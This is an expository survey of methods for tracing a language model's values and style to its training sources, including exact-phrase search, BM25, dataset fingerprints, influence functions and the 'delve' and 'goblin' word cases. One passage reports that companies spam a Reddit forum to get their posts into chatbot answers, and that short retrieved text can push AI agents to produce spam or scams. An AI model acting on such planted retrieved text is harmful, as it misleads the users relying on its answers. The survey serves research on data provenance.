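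Comparisons with surveys gave mixed results. Talk of tradition in the subreddits of US states correlated with how religious the states are (0.63), but across 32 countries the profiles had essentially no correlation with survey results (−0.03). For provenance, a mismatch with surveys matters less than how posts are filtered, because a model trains on what people post, not on what the wider population believes. The profiles cover only posts with at least ten upvotes, while a training corpus has its own filters. Olmo 3's filters favour tidy explanations, so the text they keep from a forum could have a different profile from the forum as a whole.

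Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between communities. Suppose 30% of posts on the family-advice forum favour caution, and 10% on a second forum do. A classifier that catches 80% of cautious posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would label 31% and 17% of posts as cautious, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 14. Classifying more posts would not restore the gap. If the second forum is full of sarcasm and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the posts there that aren't cautious, it would label 35% of that forum's posts as cautious, making the less cautious forum look like the more cautious one. To correct for this, an investigator needs people to label a sample from each community.

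People find some values hard to label too. Arora and colleagues had a language model label the values in chatbot replies, then asked three people to check the labels. At least one person agreed with the model 99% of the time for violence, but only 38% for empathy. The researchers think people expect empathy from a chatbot and so notice it only when there is an unusual amount. People labeling posts from a forum where everyone is patient could overlook the patience for the same reason.

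Using a single classifier for both the forum and the assistant puts their scores on the same scale, but it can also create a false match. If the classifier labels formal politeness as benevolence, a polite forum and a polite assistant will appear to share a value that neither has expressed.

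## Searching and counting the corpus

Suppose someone asks the assistant about lending money to a brother, and it replies, "Only lend what you can afford to lose." If the training data is public, an investigator can search it for that sentence, for pages on the same subject, or for pages that take the same view. Most of these methods need little enough computation to run on a very large corpus, because they work mainly with text. They can show that the model was exposed to a passage or that its reply resembles one, but not that the passage helped cause the reply.

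### Matching exact phrases

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches all the training data, from pretraining through post-training, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading that much text for every reply would be far too slow, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. This puts all the places where someone wrote "afford to lose" next to each other, and the tool can find them by halving the list about 40 times. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the reply, the tool looks up everything from that word to the end of the reply. The corpus will almost never contain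 all of that text, but the entry with the longest matching opening must be next to where the text would have been in the list. The search takes 4.46 seconds for an average reply of 458 tokens.

Many of these matches are common phrases. The tool therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by the words they share with the prompt and reply. An AI judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. The tool also merges overlapping matches, so it can highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out.

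In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the phrase was in the training data. But the line is well known from a Hobbit film and probably appears on many pages, so the model could have learned it without the fan fiction. Liu and colleagues say users should not interpret the matches as causes.

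The tool is also poorly suited to tracing values, because people usually express them in ordinary words. The filter might well discard "Only lend what you can afford to lose", for example, because it contains no rare words. If the filter kept the sentence and 10,000 pages contained it, a particular page from the family-advice forum would have a one in a thousand chance of being among the ten.

The absence of a match doesn't rule out influence, since a model can learn from a page and express the idea in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that just renaming the variables in longer pieces of code broke the exact matches into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

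Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, applied this kind of matching to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Across 26,382 English answers, about 3.1% of the tokens matched training text. The most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, a debate about utilitarianism on debate.org, a pastor's blog, and a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The researchers warn that these are only recurring matches in wording, which are not enough to identify the communities behind the model's morals. Some matches were phrases from the question or the names of ethical theories. An essay on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann appears twice in the list, under two web addresses, with 7,280 matches each.

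Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training text instead of reproducing it. They are probably right, but their figures are weaker evidence than they look. The filter had already discarded the more common phrases, so the true overlap is higher than 3.1%. They also found 86% of the matched text in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its final decision, but the decision is presumably much shorter.

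### Ranking documents by similarity

An investigator can find reworded sources by ranking documents on how similar they are to the reply. BM25, a formula from the search engines of the 1980s and 1990s, does this by counting shared words. For a document D, it adds up the following over every word q in the query:

IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

Here f is the number of times q appears in D, and k and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(q) gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain q. If 20,000 of a million documents contain "brother" and 200 contain "guarantor", the weights are 3.9 and 8.5. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so in a document of average length, ten mentions count only about twice as much as one.

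The BM25 formula doesn't use the model. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) therefore uses BM25 as a baseline, to test how well one can trace facts without access to a model. If two assistants gave the same reply to the same question, BM25 would return the same documents for both, even if only one of them had trained on those documents. Its results also differ greatly from those of influence functions. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods' top 100 documents had only 11% in common for a small OLMo 2 model.

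Embedding methods compare the meanings of texts instead of their words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A page about "giving my sister cash" could therefore match a reply about lending to a brother.

### A test with invented articles

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how often methods of this kind find the right document. They had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles on things that don't exist, so that a model could learn the facts only from those articles. They trained nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on FakeWiki and asked questions with answers of at most five words. A method succeeded if its ten highest-ranked documents included one containing the answer.

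FakeWiki also contains rewritten versions of each article. Some paraphrase it and others place its facts in an article on an unrelated subject, and both kinds count as correct sources. The misleading look-alikes, which the researchers call anti-documents, keep an article's subject and most of its wording but change or remove the facts needed for the answers. They never count as correct, so a method that matches only on subject will make mistakes.

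The table shows how often each method succeeded, as a percentage averaged over the nine models.

| How the researchers asked | Best of eleven standard methods | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
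| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Nine of the eleven standard methods compare embeddings. The other two measure shared sequences of words. They almost never succeeded, but they are cruder than BM25, which the researchers didn't test. SteerFuse combines embeddings with a comparison between the reply and the model's activations as it processes each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained on replies with known sources, with the look-alikes used as some of the wrong answers.

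Li and colleagues didn't report results without the look-alikes, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the look-alikes caused or how much they helped ScoringModel in training. The models' own training text also seems to have included them. If a model learned a false fact from a look-alike, that was the source of its answer, but the test would count the look-alike as wrong.

Tracing a value is probably harder than tracing a FakeWiki fact. ScoringModel needs many replies with known sources, and nobody has these for an assistant's caution about family loans. Each FakeWiki fact comes from one article and its variants, whereas thousands of communities recommend caution. An assistant's values also tend to show in answers about something else. This is most like the indirect questions, on which even the best method failed more than 80% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank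 does not definitively establish cause.

### Counting opinions

Another approach is to count the opinions in a whole corpus and check whether the model's output expresses the same ones. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for politics, using the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics subsets.

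Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included anything non-political. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the political stances in each dataset and those of the model trained on it.

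| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
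| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The labels contain many errors. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. It also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. It must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, because it gave only 6% of Dolma 3 any political label. Some of that 6% could still be errors, but the researchers' second test, on web documents, included no neutral ones and so can't be used to estimate how many.

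As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents by news outlet. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and 1.34% of RefinedWeb, while right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20% and 0.22%. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% of those documents would have come from left-leaning outlets, compared with 85% in Dolma 3.

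To measure stances, the researchers used eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration. They asked the models about 239 statements from European voting advice tools, collecting 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings, instructions and repeated samples. A stance of 1 means that the model always favours a policy, and −1 that it always opposes it. For the training data, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the stance was:

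(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59.

The correlations average 0.88. Olmo 3's correlation is already high before post-training, so Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining establishes the match between data and model. Olmo 3's ranking of values can still have moved most during post-training, as the other finding reports, because a correlation measures only the pattern across the eight policies. It would stay the same if post-training doubled the strength of every stance.

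### From correlation to cause

Ceron and colleagues describe these correlations as associative and don't claim that the models learned their politics from their training data. The main difficulty is that the stances in the pretraining datasets are nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956 and with the pretrained Olmo 3 at 0.92. Mathematically, RefinedWeb must then correlate with Olmo 3 at 0.76 or more, even though Olmo 3 wasn't trained on it. The method therefore can't identify which dataset a model learned from, let alone which community.

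The researchers chose datasets with as little overlap as possible, but Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb both come from Common Crawl and may contain many of the same pages. Even separate pages could express the same views because their writers live in the same societies. For instance, stronger environmental protection is popular in many places, so a model could match a dataset on this policy without having learned the view from it.

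The study also has few independent cases. Each correlation rests on eight policies, and the models come from only three families. A better test would be a policy on which the datasets disagree, to see whether the models disagree in the same way, but all the datasets lean the same way on every policy. Pythia, unlike the other models, slightly favours limits on migration, although its training data leans slightly against them. Because Pythia gave many unusable answers, this isn't strong evidence against learning from the data, but it doesn't support it either.

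In some documents, people also report a view they don't hold, as the forum members did when they quoted a popular writer to disagree. GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to judge the overall thrust of a text, but it might still label a news story as opposing migration if the story quotes a speech against migration at length. In a test on 200 documents, its labels were correct 78% of the time on average, and 69% of the time for policies on law and order.

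Common topics in the post-training data include stereotypes, harm and respect, alongside words such as "request" and "assistant", so some of its left-leaning documents are probably chatbot replies that refuse to write something offensive. Other models wrote most of Olmo 3's training replies, so a strong correlation at this stage may mean that Olmo 3 learned to answer like GPT-4.1 rather than that it took its politics from an online community.

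### Pages a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and list the pages they used. These citations show only what text the assistant received while answering, so frequent citations of Reddit don't establish that Reddit shaped its values. The assistant may have given the same answers without that text. OLMoTrace searches the training data instead, and only after the model has finished its reply.

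*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a subreddit about biohacking, where people discuss supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were spamming the subreddit to get their posts into chatbots' answers, and the moderators banned new posts on both subjects. Koebler also reported research in which 13 words of text retrieved from a site such as Reddit could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scams.

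A post can affect answers through search on the day it appears, without any change to the model's parameters, and the effect ends when searches stop returning it. A value learned in training remains when search is off, and no citation shows where it came from. An investigator should therefore ask the same questions with search turned off. If the assistant is still cautious about lending to a brother, its caution doesn't depend on the cited threads.

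*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) addresses these questions separately for state-controlled news. Using 118 million articles, it measures the share of web training text that comes from state media, which reaches 17.8% for Uyghur, and tests whether retrieving such articles influences models' answers. The same text can influence models through both retrieval and training, since a later crawl may collect the biohacking posts and a developer may train the next model on them.

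## Stylistic fingerprints of training sources

People who write in the same place often share habits that have little to do with their opinions. Members of the family-advice forum might write in short paragraphs, call a brother "DB" and sign off with "good luck". If the assistant had picked up such habits, an investigator might recognise the forum from the assistant's style, even if the training data were secret. Researchers have shown that something like this works for very large web datasets, but there is much less evidence for single communities. A match in style also doesn't establish that the assistant's values came from the same community.

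### Telling writers apart

Stylometry measures writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. It relies mostly on choices writers make without much thought. Function words such as "of", "but" and "which" are the classic example, because people need them whatever the subject and differ in how often they use each one. Punctuation, sentence structure and layout are also useful. A program counts these features in texts by known writers, and a classifier learns which counts go with which writer.

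Many of the counts are of n-grams, runs of n neighbouring items. In "Only lend what you can afford to lose", "lend what" is a 2-gram of words and "aff" is a 3-gram of characters. Replacing each word with its part of speech gives patterns such as pronoun-auxiliary-verb ("you can afford"), which keep the sentence's structure but not its topic.

In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each language model as an author. A simple classifier using three kinds of n-grams sorted essays by people, ChatGPT and Claude with an average score of 0.911 out of 1. Similar classifiers did about as well on unfamiliar subjects but missed many more texts by unfamiliar models. LLaMA models of different sizes had similar styles, and McGovern and colleagues thought such similarities within a family suggested that style may come from the training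 data. This is only a hint, because models in one family also share a design and a developer.

### Telling datasets apart

A more direct approach is to look for a fingerprint first in the data and then in the output of models trained on it. Mansour and Heckel (2024) did both in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. The figures below are from the revised version (Mansour and Heckel, 2025), which they presented at NeurIPS in December 2025.

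Dataset classification, a method borrowed from research on images, involves training a classifier on texts from several datasets and testing whether it can tell which dataset a new text came from. One study's main test used C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which different teams made from Common Crawl with similar language filtering, quality rules and deduplication. The classifier was a language model with 160 million parameters, whose last layer was replaced by one that gives each dataset a score. After training on 160 million tokens from each dataset, it identified the source of 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

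People find it hard to tell which dataset a text came from. After studying examples from C4 and FineWeb, two machine learning researchers sorted 100 new texts by dataset and got 63% right. The classifier got about 87% right on the same two datasets. It did better with longer texts, and its accuracy on the three-way test rose to 95.2% when Mansour and Heckel joined texts from the same dataset into blocks of 2,048 tokens.

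To find out how the classifier told C4 texts from FineWeb texts, researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite texts from both datasets in three ways and trained a new classifier on each version. They also tested classifiers on text with its layout removed by fixed rules, and on word counts alone. Random guessing would score 50% on each test.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
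| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely, keeping the length and content | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Changing the wording made little difference, but changing the layout made a large one. The third rewrite also shortened the texts, from an average of 621 tokens to 489 for FineWeb, so formatting may not account for the whole drop. No single feature explains the fingerprint. The datasets also differ in subject matter, and those with looser filters contain much more advertising.

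C4 and FineWeb both draw on the general web and probably include many of the same forums, so much of what the classifier detects comes from how engineers processed the pages. In another dataset, DCLM-Baseline, the text-extraction software often put blank lines between sentences, and classifiers could distinguish that dataset from any of six others at least 97% of the time. Such processing marks make it harder to trace communities, because a thread from the family-advice forum could carry a different fingerprint in each dataset, and two forums with opposing views would carry the same marks within one dataset.

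### From the data to the model's output

The fingerprints persist in the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three models that had each trained on a single dataset: Falcon 7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM 7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. Each model wrote 8,192 texts, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of these texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of texts from the datasets themselves.

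The classifier wasn't trained on any model's output, so it can't have succeeded by learning the quirks of the three models. But these datasets are easier to tell apart than C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and each makes up all of its model's pretraining data, whereas a forum would be a tiny part of a mixture.

Post-training weakens the fingerprint without removing it. In a two-way test between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the classifier correctly identified the source of 99.0% of original texts and 97.4% of texts generated by the pretrained models. Its accuracy fell to 89.1% on texts from instruction-tuned versions of the models, roughly quadrupling the error rate.

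### Estimating the mixture

A language model that starts from a random token should write texts that resemble its training sources in roughly the proportions of its training data. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models of 1.3 billion parameters with known mixtures. One had trained on books, code from GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and the other on these plus scientific papers, C4 and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They classified 2,048 texts from each model by source, and the shares were close to the true ones for most sources. The main error was labeling some Common Crawl text as C4, which is understandable because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl.

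An investigator who knows how often the classifier is wrong can correct the estimate. Suppose it labels 90% of texts from source A as A, but also gives that label to 20% of texts from everywhere else. If a is A's true share, then:

observed share = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

If the observed share is 31%, then 0.31 = 0.2 + 0.7a, so a is 0.11 / 0.7, or about 16%. More than half of the texts labelled A came from somewhere else. With several sources, the investigator measures how often texts from each source receive each label and solves a set of similar equations.

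The corrected figure depends heavily on the error rates. If the classifier wrongly labelled 25% of other texts as A, rather than 20%, the same 31% would mean a true share of about 9%. The investigator normally measures these rates on text from the sources, and they may differ for model-written text. With 2,048 texts, sampling error adds an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way.

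Small sources are much harder to detect. If the family-advice forum supplied one page in 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, it would raise the observed share from 20% to 20.007%. An investigator would need well over a hundred million texts to detect that difference, and would need to know the error rates almost exactly.

### Sources missing from the list

The classifier's scores for the listed sources add up to 100%, so it has to assign every text to one of them. Suppose the listed sources are a parenting forum, a legal-advice forum and a games forum, but the assistant learned how to give advice from newspaper columns. The classifier would pick whichever forum reads most like a newspaper column, possibly with high confidence. An "other" category helps only if its examples resemble the missing source.

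In the reverse test, Mansour and Heckel applied the seven-source classifier to text from the model trained on only four of those sources. It assigned almost no texts to scientific papers or Stack Exchange, though it again labeled some Common Crawl text as C4. The classifier therefore seldom reported a source the model hadn't trained on when that source was clearly different from the ones it had. But the classifier's options included every source the model had trained on, so the test doesn't show what happens when one is missing.

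Stack Exchange is the nearest thing to a source community in these experiments, but its many sites share a distinctive question-and-answer format, which makes it an easy case. Neither Mansour and Heckel nor McGovern and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise an individual subreddit or forum in a model's output.

Two subreddits would be harder to separate, since they share a website and often some members. Mansour and Heckel describe a general version of this problem, in which two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. For example, accountants might write 70% of the posts in one subreddit and students 30%, with the proportions reversed in the other. If each group wrote the same way in both, even a classifier that always recognised an accountant would name the right subreddit only 70% of the time, however much it was trained.

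### Style from other causes

Models trained on the same data can still develop different styles. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. A classifier trained on the models' output identified which model wrote a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When only the starting parameters differed, its accuracy was 39.9%. The order of the data had more effect on how often the models used particular words.

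Differences in data seem to matter more than differences in data order or starting parameters. The same kind of classifier distinguished six public models trained on different data with 85.0% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. The differences due to order and starting parameters also shrank as Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens. They may never vanish, since *SeedPrints* reports that biases in an untrained model's predictions remain detectable throughout training.

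An investigator therefore can't conclude that two assistants had different sources just because their styles differ. Mansour and Heckel's classifier has less of a problem with this because it learns each style from the source itself. Random variation would cause an error only if it happened to resemble the style of another listed source.

Post-training is a more serious obstacle. McGovern and colleagues found that tuning a model for chat clearly changed its fingerprint. Chat tuning also makes the mixture test difficult to run, because an assistant given a single random token tends to reply with an offer of help. Mansour and Heckel therefore gave seven assistants requests from OpenHermes, a public collection of instructions, and trained classifiers to identify which assistant wrote each reply.

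The small classifier could tell most pairs of assistants apart, but on OpenHermes requests it was wrong 48.7% of the time for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which is close to chance. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The two assistants were easier to tell apart on requests from two other collections, so Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3 may have trained on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes requests. To test whether such training could have this effect, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The large classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish what DeepSeek did.

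An investigator tracing a stylistic fingerprint in Olmo 3's answers would probably find GPT-4.1, one of the models it learned from, before finding any forum.

Even a correct match in style might be weak evidence of where a model's values came from. If someone rewrote the family-advice forum's threads as encyclopedia articles, a model could learn the forum's caution from them without its style. A model could also learn from the forum to write short paragraphs but get its attitude to money from another source. *Subliminal Learning* describes an extreme case, in which a model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too, although an investigator reading them would find nothing about owls. This happens only when both models start from the same base model.

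### The case of "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's style to a group of people concerns the word "delve". In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that it was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Elezea's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024) relays an explanation that the journalist Alex Hern offered the same year. AI companies pay people in poorer English-speaking countries to judge chatbot replies, and Hern suggested that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because the word is common in those people's English, particularly in Nigeria.

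*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) objects that this account assumes a causal link between Nigerian English and ChatGPT's vocabulary. According to the paper, "delve" is an established word in Nigeria, but that doesn't show that Nigerian raters are the reason ChatGPT uses it.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked at several possible reasons for ChatGPT's overuse of the word. They first identified 21 word forms that ChatGPT overuses and that had recently become much more common in biomedical abstracts. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote, compared with 0.3 in human-written biomedical abstracts and 0.5 in Wikipedia, so imitation of such text can't easily explain the excess.

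They then checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the 21 forms were especially common. This counts only slightly against Hern's explanation, because most of the national samples have about a million words, and "delve" appears only about twice per million words in a large collection of mostly news text. A country where people used the word twice as often might have four occurrences in its sample instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

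Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found five occurrences of forms of "delve" in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 22 in about seven million words of American English. The Nigerian rate is roughly four times the American one, but it rests on only five occurrences.

A word's popularity in a country matters only if it affects how raters choose between replies. Juzek and Ward first tested this by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, but the results were inconclusive. The participants disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

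In a larger experiment, Juzek and Ward (*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared a pretrained Llama model with its post-trained version to find words that had become more frequent. The rate of "nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. They then made pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of nearly the same length, one with many such words and one with few. They recruited 400 people to choose between them, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

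The preference is small, but training on many comparisons could amplify it. This is reasonable evidence that human feedback contributes to the overuse of some words. It isn't evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward left out abstracts containing that word. It also doesn't support a regional explanation, because they had no comparison group, such as American raters, who might have made the same choices. In their earlier paper, they suggested that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which could happen in any country.

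Chooi tested the regional explanation more directly, using a change in who did the rating. Scale AI, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta, which makes Llama, used Scale AI, so Nigerian raters may have influenced the first model and not the second. For each model, Chooi compared the frequencies of word pairs with those in American and Nigerian English, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The comparison was:

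D = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English

D rises when a model moves closer to Nigerian English relative to American English. It was similar for the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but rose during Llama 2's post-training and fell during Llama 3.1's. After post-training, Llama 2 also tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi connects Llama 2's use of "it is" to a preference for formal English in Nigeria.

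This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing a model's style to a named community, though raters shape a model by choosing between replies, not by supplying text as forum members do. The result could also be due to the many other changes Meta made to post-training between the two models, or the Nigerian and American samples may contain different kinds of writing. A collection with more formal documents would have fewer contractions whatever country it came from.

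The counts for "delve" itself were too small to be conclusive. Post-training raised them from one to seven for Llama 2 and from two to twelve for Llama 3.1. The finished Llama 3.1 used the word more often than the finished Llama 2, even though Llama 3.1 was the model without the suspected Nigerian raters. Together, the studies make human feedback a likely cause of ChatGPT's unusual vocabulary, but they don't show that "delve" came from Nigerian English.

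### The case of "goblin"

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI could sort ChatGPT's replies by the personality each user had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. An outsider without this data might have suspected that the word came from fantasy fiction or gaming forums.

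The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also compared the reinforcement learning rewards for answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

Mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using the Nerdy instructions. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with more mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons than expected. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

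This account is far more convincing than the one about "delve", because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, follow the word through training and find it in the later data. It is still weaker evidence than a retraining test. Mentions dropped after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, but that mainly shows the effect of no longer using its instructions. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and OpenAI reports no results for a model trained after these changes.

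OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. If a language model supplied the scores, gaming and fantasy forums in that model's training data could still have influenced ChatGPT.

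## Influence functions and what they recover

Influence functions are an attempt to estimate, from a model's gradients, how a training example affected its behavior, such as whether a page from the family-advice forum made the model more cautious about lending to a brother. Text searches and style classifiers can't show such effects. Influence functions score a training example against a query, which here means a prompt and the reply the investigator wants to explain. The score estimates how much worse the model would be at predicting that reply if it had trained without the example.

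Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to machine learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied them to large language models, including one with 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

### Deriving the score

Suppose a model trains on n examples and ends with the parameters θ* that make its average loss as low as possible. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become:

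θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

L(θ, z) is the loss on example z. Setting ε to zero gives the original model. If ε is −1/n instead, z's share of the average loss cancels, which is the same as removing z.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

Raising ε adds a pull from z, and the parameters move until the pull of the whole training set balances it. How far they have to move depends on how quickly the average gradient changes along the way. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that records this. Differentiating the condition above at ε = 0 gives:

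H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts a training example's gradient into a change in the model's parameters. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data constrains the parameters more, so the same gradient moves them less.

The last step is to multiply this movement by the gradient of the query's loss. For removal, ε is −1/n and the minus signs cancel:

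estimated rise in the query's loss = (1/n) × ∇L(θ*, query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

A positive score means the example supported the reply. Researchers usually drop the 1/n factor because it is the same for every example. They can also replace the query's loss with another measurement, such as the strength of a trait.

### A case to check by hand

A simple example is a model with one parameter, m, that learns the mean of ten numbers, nine 0s and one 10. Its loss on a number x is ½(m − x)², so its average loss is lowest at the mean, m = 1.

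The gradient for the 10 is m − x, or 1 − 10 = −9. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The formula gives dm/dε = 9, and removing the 10 means setting ε to −0.1, so the predicted change in the mean is −0.9. The actual change is −1.0, because only 0s remain.

The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing the 10 also removes a tenth of the curvature, leaving 0.9. Dividing the predicted 0.9 by this remaining curvature gives the correct answer of 1.0. With a million numbers instead of ten, the error would be one part in a million.

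If the query is another 10, its loss starts at 40.5 and its gradient is −9, so the formula predicts a rise of (−9) × (−0.9) = 8.1. The true rise is 9.5. If the query is a 0, the formula predicts that its loss will fall by 0.9, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 0.5. The formula gets the direction right both times but estimates the size poorly, even though the loss has a single minimum and the model has reached it.

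### What the approximations leave out

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways of replacing it.

Gradient similarity leaves out curvature and gives a training example a high score if the example and the query pull the parameters in similar directions. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The query pulls equally on both, one document pulls only on the first, and another pulls just as hard but only on the second. Gradient similarity gives the two documents the same score. The full formula scores the second document 100 times as high, because its pull can move the parameters much further.

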